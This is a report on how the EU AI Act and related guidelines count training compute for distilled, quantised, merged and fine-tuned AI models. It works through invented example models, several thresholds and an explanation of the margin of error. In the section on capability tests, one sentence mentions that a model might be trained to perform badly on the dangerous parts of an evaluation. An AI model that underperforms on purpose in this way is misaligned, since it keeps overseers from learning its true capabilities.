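# How AI Laws Treat Distilled, Compressed and Derivative Models

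## How one model is made from another, and how laws measure models

A derived model is an AI model that someone makes from another model instead of building it from scratch. The practice is routine. A company that owns a large language model may use it to train a smaller one that costs less to run, or may compress the large one to fit on cheaper hardware. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, other companies train it further for their own purposes. The resulting models can be very capable, even though their makers used little computing power to produce them.

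That last fact complicates lawmaking because the main rules on advanced AI, especially in the European Union and the United States, determine which models they cover largely by the amount of computation used in training. Anyone who writes or applies such a rule must decide how to treat a model whose abilities rest partly on computation spent on a different model, perhaps years earlier and in another company's data centre. Legislators and regulators have answered this question differently, and some have not answered it at all. To follow their answers, readers need to know roughly how these models are made and how the computation is counted.

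### Weights, training and the forward pass

A language model is a very long list of numbers and a fixed scheme for calculating with them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call the numbers parameters and their arrangement the architecture. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the values passing through the model, and people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably. To run the model, a computer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns them into numbers. It then multiplies these by the weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. This calculation is called a forward pass. To generate text, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass to choose the next one.

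Training sets a model's weights, which start out as random numbers. The computer runs a forward pass on existing text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to find which way each weight should move to make the right token a little more probable. It then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the cycle over billions or trillions of tokens. The long first stage, on broad data, is called pre-training. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, chosen set of data.

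The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two operations. The backward pass costs twice as much, because the computer has to work out two sets of derivatives for each layer. One shows how to change the layer's weights, and the other carries the calculation back to the layer before. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives both figures from the matrix multiplications involved, and they add up to six operations per parameter per token. Hence two estimates:

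- a forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token
- training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The estimates are rough and leave out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) treats it as small if the model's internal width exceeds a twelfth of the number of tokens it processes together. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, a model about 8,000 wide would need texts of some 64,000 tokens before attention took up most of the training computation. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only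 some of their parameters, the estimates should count only the parameters in use. These details matter little for legal thresholds, because the thresholds are set at powers of ten and the European Commission accepts an error of 30% in a developer's estimate.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer can use either the teacher's text or its probabilities, and the choice makes a large difference to the cost.

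Training the student on the teacher's text is simpler. The developer sends the teacher questions, exercises or opening lines, collects the answers, usually discards the poor ones, and trains the student on the rest as if people had written them. Such text is one kind of synthetic data, which is training data generated by a model. This method requires only ordinary access to the teacher, so any customer of a chat service could do it, technically speaking. The teacher runs one forward pass per generated token, and training the student takes the usual six operations per parameter per token.

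Working from probabilities gives the student more to learn from at each step. In ordinary training the target at each position is the one token that the author of the text wrote. If q(x) is the probability the model gives to that token, the training procedure minimises −log q(x). For distillation the developer runs the teacher over the same text and keeps its whole list of probabilities, p. The quantity to minimise, as Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set it out, is then in its simplest form

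−Σ p(a) log q(a),

where the sum runs over every token *a* in the vocabulary. It is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose the text runs "she poured the milk into the" and the next word is "bowl". The ordinary target is "bowl" and nothing else. A teacher might put 40% on "bowl", 30% on "glass", 15% on "jug" and almost nothing on "sky", and the student learns from all of it. Targets of this kind go by the name of soft labels. Researchers have not agreed on why they help; one explanation that Busbridge and colleagues cite is that the relative probabilities of the wrong answers carry information too.

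To get full soft labels, a developer needs the teacher's weights or a service that discloses its probabilities. The method therefore suits companies distilling their own models and anyone working from an open-weight model, one whose weights are public. The developer also has to run the teacher on every token in the student's training data, including text written by people. With a large teacher and a long corpus, this can take far more compute than training the student.

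### Quantisation, pruning, merging and fine-tuning

Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely without changing its design. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Reducing that to four bits leaves only sixteen possible values, so the software divides the weights into small groups, gives each group its own scale, and rounds every weight to the nearest of sixteen steps on that scale. In a step called calibration, better methods first run a sample of text through the original model to find which rounding errors would disturb its output most, then adjust the rounding to match. The four-bit model has the same number of parameters but takes up about a quarter of the memory, and producing it takes little more computation than running the sample through the original.

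Pruning removes weights from a model. The developer scores the weights by their size or by how much the output changes without them, then deletes the least useful, individually or in whole blocks and layers. Scoring takes about as little compute as calibration. However, heavy pruning damages a model, and developers usually repair it with further training, often using the unpruned original as the teacher. This training requires the usual amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, lists pruning, quantisation and distillation together as ways to cut the computation a model needs in use while keeping or even improving its performance.

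Merging takes two or more models with the same architecture, normally descendants of one original, and combines their weights number by number. The simplest method is to average them. This takes a few operations per parameter, or about 10^11 for a model with 70 billion parameters, which is negligible compared with the computation used to train the models being merged.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an earlier developer's finished model on new data, which slightly changes its weights. The training formula still applies, but the number of tokens is small. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used in pre-training. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The new data may well be another model's output, in which case the fine-tuned model derives from two models, one that supplied its weights and one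 that supplied its training data.

### Why legislators count compute

In Recital 111, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, legislators attributed systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities" and called training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for those capabilities. The approximation relies on scaling laws, the observed patterns in how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Useful abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that during the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, arithmetic performance stayed near zero in the smaller models and then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

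An approximation can still make a good legal test if it is easy to apply. A developer can work out training compute from the design of the model, or from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. A cloud company can check the figure from its own records without seeing the data or the architecture. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold, as the legislators observed in *Recital 112*. Larger runs also cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million.

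The alternative is a capability-based obligation, which depends on what a model can do, regardless of the compute used to train it. The EU has one alongside its compute test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Testing capabilities addresses the real concern more directly than measuring compute, but it is much harder to administer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the difficulties. Test questions leak into training data, and evaluators using different methods get different results. A developer might train a model to do badly on the dangerous parts of a test. Evaluators can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one, and they can test a model only after the developer has paid to train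 it. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine closely, then use capability tests to decide what safeguards those models need.

One of their arguments is that developers cannot easily dodge a compute threshold, because less training compute generally means a less capable model. But they make this point for "a given model architecture and training algorithm", with a developer who trains from scratch in mind, so it fits derived models badly. A developer who distils can use less compute on the student because someone has already used a great deal to train the teacher. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned for this reason that distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models may quickly make compute thresholds a poor proxy for risk. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's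 research centre which Heim co-wrote, accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now train on data from other models. They still think compute is the best proxy available before release. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, similarly argues that thresholds remain useful for screening but miss the capability that developers pack into compressed models for consumer hardware. The Commission, too, has called training compute an "imperfect proxy", as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

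A capability test would measure a model's abilities regardless of where they came from, but the result of a compute test depends on which operations are counted. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and that the industry has no agreed standard.

### Four example models

This report uses four invented models to compare the rules. Teacher is a closed model, meaning its developer sells access but keeps the weights private. Quantised Copy is Teacher in 4-bit form. Student is a small model distilled from Teacher. Modified Open Model is an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters that one company trained using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company fine-tuned on text generated by Teacher.

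| Model | Size and data | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 400 billion parameters, 100 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^14 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Quantised Copy | Teacher's weights at 4 bits, 1 million tokens for calibration | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^6 | 8 × 10^17 |
| Student | 10 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^10 × (1.5 × 10^13) | 9 × 10^23 |
| Modified Open Model (fine-tuning only) | 70 billion parameters, 4 billion tokens | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) | 1.7 × 10^21 |

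These numbers are easier to grasp as chip time. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. At this rate, Teacher would occupy 50,000 chips for nearly four months, and Student would occupy 1,000 chips for three weeks. On a single chip, fine-tuning Modified Open Model would take about 940 hours, and making Quantised Copy would take 27 minutes.

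Quantised Copy is Teacher with its weights rounded, and making it took one three-hundred-millionth of the compute used to make Teacher. Its weights need about 200 gigabytes, compared with 800 for Teacher's at 16 bits. Counting only the conversion gives a compute figure far below every threshold, while treating the copy as Teacher gives 2.4 × 10^26.

The fine-tuning that produced Modified Open Model adds less than 0.03% to the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP the original developer used. Generating 4 billion tokens with Teacher, which has 400 billion parameters, takes 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP. That is almost twice as much as the fine-tuning, but only about 0.05% of what the original developer used.

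Student is the hard case. Busbridge and colleagues split the cost of distillation into three parts: training the student, running the teacher to produce its targets, and training the teacher in the first place. They include or leave out the teacher's parts according to whether the teacher already exists and whether its owner has other uses for it. Engineers do this to plan a budget, but a legislator faces the same choice, and for Student it gives these totals:

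| What goes into the sum | Student's total, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Student's own training | 9 × 10^23 |
| The same, plus Teacher's writing of 1 trillion of the tokens (8 × 10^23) | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Student's own training, plus Teacher's soft labels for all 15 trillion tokens (1.2 × 10^25) | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Any of these, plus Teacher's training | above 2.4 × 10^26 |

Generating the soft labels took over thirteen times as much compute as training Student, because Teacher has forty times as many parameters and a forward pass uses a third as much compute as a training step. The highest compute total for the same weights is more than 260 times the lowest. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26. Student falls below both thresholds, between them or above both, depending on how the compute is counted.

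There are arguments for each method. Leaving out Teacher's training compute ignores a source of Student's ability. But Teacher may be used to train a hundred students as well as to serve paying users, and adding all of its training compute to each student's total counts the same operations a hundred times. A developer who distils from a closed model also may not know how much compute was used to train it.

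The chapters on particular laws therefore cover the same three questions for each law. The first is whether the parent model's compute counts towards the derived model's. How a law treats Student depends almost entirely on the answer. The second is whether the law treats the derived model as a new model or as the old one. For Quantised Copy, this determines whether a few minutes of rounding create new duties or leave the old ones in place. The third is who is responsible for the derived model. For Modified Open Model, it could be the company that published the original, the company that fine-tuned it, or the developer of Teacher, who may not know that Modified Open Model exists.

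## How the EU AI Act counts the compute behind a distilled model

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model that has them is a systemic-risk model. Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. How the threshold applies to a distilled model depends on the meaning of "cumulative", which Article 51 does not define.

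Under recital 111, cumulative compute covers the "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A teacher model that writes training text for a student model is generating synthetic data, so at least some of the teacher's compute must count. But the recital does not mention distillation, and recitals are not binding, although they help courts interpret the law.

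Most of the detail comes from an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and providers may disagree with the guidelines. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the office expects providers to have already checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria. *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* (CADE) reports that the office still prefers technical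 discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers for cases where those fail.

Neither the threshold nor the guidelines appear to have changed in 2026. The Commission can adjust the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and accepts that it must do so when technology requires it. The year's main amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July. *EU AI Act News* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's account of the changes, mentions no change to Article 51. It dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one passage and to 18 July 2026 in another. Both dates appear to be mistakes, because the firm describes the same 10^23 criterion as before, and in May 2026 the Commission was still offering only the version of 18 July 2025.

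### Two definitions of training compute

In paragraph 118 of the guidelines, the European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which is roughly the six operations per parameter per token of the model's own training. For a systemic-risk model, and for working out whether a model is one, it means the wider cumulative total. A developer therefore compares the narrow count with 10^23 FLOP, the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, and the wide count with 10^25. (Readers who check the official text will find that its cross-references point to paragraphs 115 and 116 for these definitions. The numbering has slipped, and the definitions are in 118 and 119.)

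The student model's own training took 9 × 10^23 FLOP. It generates text and exceeds the 10^23 threshold even without the teacher's compute, so it is very probably a general-purpose model under the Act. Its provider has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

The narrow definition is harder to apply to smaller students. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using Teacher's soft labels throughout. The student's own training takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, well under the 10^23 threshold, but Teacher's forward passes take 1.6 × 10^24. Those passes supply the targets for every parameter update but change no weights themselves, and the Commission does not address whether they contribute "directly" to the updates. It treats 10^23 as only a guide, so a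 model below that figure is still a general-purpose model if, exceptionally, it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

### What goes into the cumulative total

The general rule for the wide count, in paragraph 119, is that providers should include all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission chose a broad rule because training methods change too quickly for a complete list, and then gave examples of compute to include and exclude.

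If a model is trained on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, its provider must count the compute for the forward passes that generated the data, including any data the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them all to find the best 10. This rule can affect the total more than any other part of the calculation, since developers who filter strictly may discard most of what the teacher model generates.

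Under paragraph 121, a developer that merges models, averages their weights or starts training from existing weights adds the compute used to produce those weights to the new model's total. Quantised Copy consists of Teacher's weights, so on this reasoning its total includes Teacher's full 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, although the annex does not mention quantisation. Modified Open Model's total includes the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of its base model, plus negligible compute for fine-tuning and for generating Teacher's text, and stays below 10^25 FLOP. Whether the company that fine-tuned it becomes a provider depends on a separate threshold, one-third of the original model's compute, which the next chapter explains.

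The Commission left open how to count the compute behind a merged model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Modified Open Model's base in two different ways and then averages the two sets of weights. Adding up the compute behind both sets gives about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, but that counts the base's training run twice. In the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre cited in the previous chapter, Erben and colleagues recommended counting a shared base once and adding only the compute unique to each descendant. That would put the merged model at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. It is also the more natural reading of "cumulative", since the base was trained only once.

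### What stays out, and a common misreading

In paragraph 122, the European Commission lists compute that providers may leave out, and warns that the list may change. Most distillation cases fall under the entry for "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", so the 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Teacher don't count towards Student's total. The exclusion applies whether or not the parent "coincides with the concerned model". Because the Commission treats one provider's successive versions as a single model, this wording presumably means the exclusion still applies when a company distils its own model.

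The other exclusions are:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell it from other public text
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), since these only diagnose
- research from which only people learn, including synthetic-data experiments that fail and whose results the developer discards
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
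- repeating parts of a calculation to save memory.

The compute used to generate discarded samples counts, but the compute used in failed experiments does not. If a developer keeps 10 samples out of 100, the other 90 still count, but if the developer judges the whole batch a failure and starts again, none of the 100 count. When the yield is low, it may be hard to say whether a developer filtered one large batch or ran several failed experiments before a good one.

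At least one law firm, DLA Piper, has told its readers the opposite about distillation. In its summary of the guidelines, it wrote that distilled and quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "must take into account the FLOPs used in creating the original model". It concluded that smaller variants will still be general-purpose models if the larger originals were. This is a fair reading for quantised versions, because the weights are the original's, but it is wrong for distilled models on either definition. The firm was discussing the 10^23 threshold, where only compute that directly contributes to the model's own parameter updates counts, and training Teacher updated Teacher's parameters, not the distilled model's. On the wider count, paragraph 122 explicitly excludes the parent's training. A company that applied the firm's advice to the 10^25 threshold would notify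 the Commission of every small model it distilled from a large one.

### Precision and the margin of error

Paragraph 125 requires providers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones because chips can typically perform twice as many operations a second that way. The 50,000 chips that trained Teacher in nearly four months at 16 bits might take two months at 8 bits, at lower cost, but the compute would still be 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A provider who calculates compute from chip-hours must therefore use the chip's peak speed at the precision used. Using the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would give half the true figure. The rule also applies to teachers, so running Teacher in 4-bit form to write Student's training text saves money but does not reduce the count.

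Erben and colleagues recommended the same rule. They reasoned that a model trained at 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations at 16 bits. They were less sure about designs such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with one-bit operations and additions. From published energy measurements, they calculated that the usual factor of six operations per parameter per token might fall to 0.16. But that figure is a ratio of energy use, and using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations. The guidelines do not resolve the harder question of whether one-bit or integer operations are floating-point operations at all, so a developer who trained mostly with them could argue for a very low total.

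Providers may choose how to estimate compute but must document their assumptions. The 30% margin of error may be harder to meet than it looks. Erben and colleagues compared estimates based on hardware with estimates based on model design for 23 models, and the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They wanted providers to report both estimates and take their geometric mean, but the Commission asks for only one estimate.

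### Student by both routes

The result for Student depends on the method used to distill it from Teacher. The table assumes that Student started from random weights, so the rule on existing weights adds no compute to its total.

| How Student learned from Teacher | Cumulative compute, FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher wrote 1 trillion tokens, now public | 9 × 10^23 | No |
| Teacher wrote 1 trillion tokens, private, all kept | 1.7 × 10^24 | No |
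| The same, but the developer kept one sample in ten | 8.9 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, but the developer kept one sample in twelve | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Teacher supplied soft labels for all 15 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes, if soft labels count |

On the text route, Student stays below the threshold unless its developer discards much of the text Teacher generates. Because Teacher has 400 billion parameters, Student reaches the threshold at about 11.4 trillion generated tokens. The developer can rarely know the rejection rate in advance, so it has to keep a running total. That is hard if Teacher belongs to another company, because a customer knows how many tokens it bought but usually not how many parameters Teacher has. Guessing 200 billion would halve the estimate of the compute used to generate the tokens. The European Commission allows approximations where precise information is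 missing and asks providers to describe them when they notify it.

The soft-label result is an inference, because the annex doesn't mention soft labels or a teacher's output probabilities. The general rule is that all contributing compute counts, and Teacher's passes plainly contribute to Student's abilities. The exclusion covers only the compute used to *train* a parent model, so the compute used to run it still falls under the general rule. It would also be odd to count a teacher's passes when it writes a trillion tokens of text but not when it labels fifteen trillion. But the Commission spelled out the treatment of synthetic text in some detail and could have done the same for soft labels. A company could argue that labelling existing text generates no data. If that argument succeeded, Student's total would fall to 9 × 10^23.

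Even if soft labels count, Student is close to the 10^25 threshold. Its unrounded total is 1.29 × 10^25, so an honest estimate just under the threshold would still be within the 30% margin. A provider cannot, however, pick whichever figure suits it, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement.

A provider that expects to exceed the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it. The Commission wants providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, which is easy with soft labels because the developer has already chosen the teacher and the number of tokens. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model does not have high-impact capabilities. The provider of a 10-billion-parameter model that only just exceeds the threshold would have a reasonable case, since the Commission considers test results and how far the total is above the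 threshold. The provider must prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

### Where the Commission followed its advisers

Erben and colleagues were among the experts who advised the Commission while it drafted the guidelines, although their study came out afterwards. They proposed counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state. They would exclude anything that another developer could reuse for a different model.

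For distillation with soft labels, the study recommended counting the inference of a frozen teacher (one that does not change during the student's training) but not the teacher's training. The Commission adopted the exclusion, and if the reading above is right, its guidelines also count the teacher's inference. But soft labels fit the study's own test badly. If the teacher labels a fixed body of text, its probabilities do not depend on the student's state, so a developer could store them and use them to train ten students with the same vocabulary. The test works better when the teacher grades text that the student has just written, because those grades do depend on the student. The study's annex in effect acknowledges the difficulty by listing the attribution of compute in distillation as an unsolved problem.

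Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate any reusable synthetic text, but the Commission counts it unless the data is public. They argued that such text keeps its value after training, much as a human-written dataset does, and that an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it. They also wanted companies that generate their own data to be treated the same as those that buy it. They admitted that their proposal conflicts with recital 111, which names synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the recital. Its exemption for public data does reflect their concern about auditing. The Commission also settled a question the experts had raised about rejected samples by counting the compute used to generate all of them.

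Their most consequential recommendation was to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission has not done so. Teacher would still be above that threshold, but every total in Student's table would be far below it. The treatment of soft labels would then matter only for much larger students.

### Why count the teacher's inference but not its training?

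The Commission gave no reason for excluding the teacher's training. One justification is that the teacher's forward passes were run for the student, whereas its training would have happened anyway and, if included, would be counted again for every student. Another, from Erben and colleagues, is that nobody can measure how much of the compute used to train a teacher reaches a student through the data, or convert a gain in ability into a number of operations.

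These reasons are good when a company trains a large model to sell and later distils it, but weaker when it trains a very large model mainly to teach smaller ones. The exclusion still applies in the second case, although the training was done for the smaller models. If the company never sells the large model, the Act may not cover that model either, because the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research and development before they reach the market. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product, but it is unclear whether teaching a smaller model qualifies.

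The exclusion also means that similar models can have very different compute totals depending on how they were made. Suppose Teacher's developer prunes it to 10 billion parameters, then restores lost performance by training the pruned model on Teacher's soft labels for the same 15 trillion tokens. The pruned model's total is about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP because it started from Teacher's weights. Student learned from identical labels but started from random weights, so its total is about a twentieth of that, even though both models owe much of their ability to Teacher's training run. The rule counts the compute used to produce inherited weights, which are easy to trace, but not the compute behind ability that passes from one model to another through data.

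A developer near the threshold therefore has several ways to lower its total without giving up much capability. It could train on Teacher's text instead of its soft labels, or publish the synthetic data, since the exemption does not exclude data that the developer released itself. It could also distil in two stages. If Teacher were first distilled into a model with 40 billion parameters, and that model then labelled Student's 15 trillion tokens, the labelling would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^25. Student's total would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, because the intermediate model is also a parent and a parent's training does not count.

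The rule may have little influence on which distillation method companies choose, since they mostly decide on cost and results, and an intermediate teacher is often cheaper anyway. Publishing a trillion tokens of Teacher's output would also let competitors distil from it. Still, the rule gives developers no reason to prefer methods that count in full, and Erben and colleagues expected any fixed definition to push developers towards designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

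The Commission can still designate a highly capable student model that falls below the threshold, but it must first identify the model. Until a delegated act adds further criteria, the Commission recognises only the 10^25 threshold and a compute test for modified models as triggers for notification. A provider whose student meets neither does not have to report it. The scientific panel may alert the Commission to the model, and the provider's additional duties begin only when the provider learns of the designation.

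## When a modified model becomes a new model under the EU AI Act

Calculating a model's total compute requires deciding where one model ends and the next begins. Recital 97 of the AI Act acknowledges that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but no article explains when this happens or who then becomes the provider. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the Act never clearly defines an AI model, which leaves it uncertain whether the Act covers some modified models. The European Commission tried to settle the matter in its July 2025 guidelines, which set one rule for the company that made the original model and another for everyone else. The same technical work can create a new model under one rule but not under the other.

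### The original provider has one model

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the "large pre-training run", the main run on a large amount of data that builds general capabilities. Any later changes by the provider, or by a contractor working for it, are part of the same lifecycle and do not create a new model, whether they happen before or after release. The Commission defined the lifecycle broadly because developers keep reworking their models, and it named distillation, quantisation and merging as techniques that make the boundaries hard to draw.

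A provider's own model remains the same model in law however much training the provider adds. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* mentions that post-training may have taken 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1, or two-thirds as much as everything before it. If OpenAI had first sold the model without that training, the finished o1 would still not have counted as a new model. According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft that the Commission published for consultation in April 2025 was stricter, and would have treated a provider's later version as a new model once its training exceeded one-third of the original's compute. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft with the final text, confirms that the compute test now applies only to other companies.

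A provider's duties last for the model's whole lifecycle. It must keep the documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing and reducing the risks. If Teacher's developer releases Quantised Copy, the duties that already apply to Teacher also cover the copy. The developer does not file a second notification, but it has to consider whether releasing a version that needs a quarter of the memory changes the risks.

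### Everyone else: one-third of the compute

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission drew on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, under which overhauling a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. It then added an indicative test that is easier to apply, which treats a modifier as a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

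Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so one-third of the compute means one-third of the training tokens. The base of Modified Open Model has 70 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Another company could train it on almost 5 trillion more without becoming a provider. Fine-tuning on that scale is rare, and Heim and Koessler found only one case where the share of compute exceeded about 14%. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the test today and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

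The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would catch the modifiers of large models too easily. This justifies a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. But the threshold also grows with the amount of data in the original training run, and the Commission's reason does not justify that. If another 70-billion-parameter model had been trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens, a modifier would become a provider after training it on 500 billion more, a tenth of the allowance for the base of Modified Open Model. Perhaps a model trained on more data is harder to change, but the Commission did not argue this.

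The April draft set a fixed threshold for modifiers of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The company behind Modified Open Model used 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, so training on twice as much data would have made it a provider. Under the final rule, it could do about 1,250 times as much training before becoming one.

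The change left a gap for some base models below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the threshold, but the addition is only 22% of the original compute, less than the one-third used in the indicative test. Under that test, the company is not a provider and nobody has to notify the Commission. This can happen with any base model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Hacker and Holweg report that the draft guidelines had an extra rule for modifiers who pushed the combined total over the threshold. They approved of it because it stopped companies from splitting development between them. The final guidelines contain no such rule, but the Commission could still argue that the change in systemic risk was significant, since one-third is only an indicative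 figure.

The Commission also did not explain what happens when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 30% of the original model's training compute, the final version has used 1.9 times the original compute, even though no single company has passed the one-third threshold.

It may also be unclear who modified the model. Many developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through an online service, where the customer supplies the data and the developer keeps the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and treats control over the weights as an important factor. A customer who fine-tunes Teacher this way could therefore argue that Teacher's developer made the change, in which case the change is part of Teacher's lifecycle.

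### When the original compute is unknown

If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces one-third of that compute with one-third of the relevant legal threshold. That is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not.

| Original model | Training compute, FLOP | True third | Fallback |
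|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Base of Modified Open Model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

For Teacher, the fallback threshold is one twenty-fourth of the true threshold, which is a third of the model's actual training compute. With 50,000 H100 chips, a modifier would need more than five weeks to reach the true threshold and about a day and a half to reach the fallback. A company that used 10^25 FLOP to modify Teacher would be a provider if it did not know Teacher's training compute, and would stop being one if it learned the figure.

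A low fallback is a sensible precaution, and it gives modifiers a reason to ask how much compute was used to train the original model. But they have no clear right to an answer. According to the European Commission's general FAQ, the documentation that a provider prepares for the authorities covers computational resources, but the list for downstream companies includes architecture, parameters and the type and origin of the data, with no mention of compute. Teacher's developer could therefore turn a business partner into a provider by withholding the compute figure. Compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models, because anyone can count their parameters and their developers often publish the number of training tokens.

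The fallback threshold can also be too high. If the Commission designated a version of Student with a total of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP as a systemic-risk model, a third of that total would be about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, but a modifier who did not know the total could use up to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP before the modified model counted as new.

### What the modifier owes

Recital 109 limits the duties of someone who modifies a general-purpose model to "that modification or fine-tuning". The modifier adds to the existing documentation instead of rewriting it. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data cover only the data it used for the modification. A modifier based outside the EU also needs an authorised representative there. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a modifier that releases the result under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the data summary.

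The burden is much heavier if the original was a systemic-risk model. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The new provider takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, giving its compute estimate to two significant figures. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. This part of the guidelines does not repeat the limit from recital 109. A modifier could argue that the recital makes no exception for systemic-risk models, but this would help little in practice, since nobody can test the dangerous capabilities of a modification separately from the model it changed.

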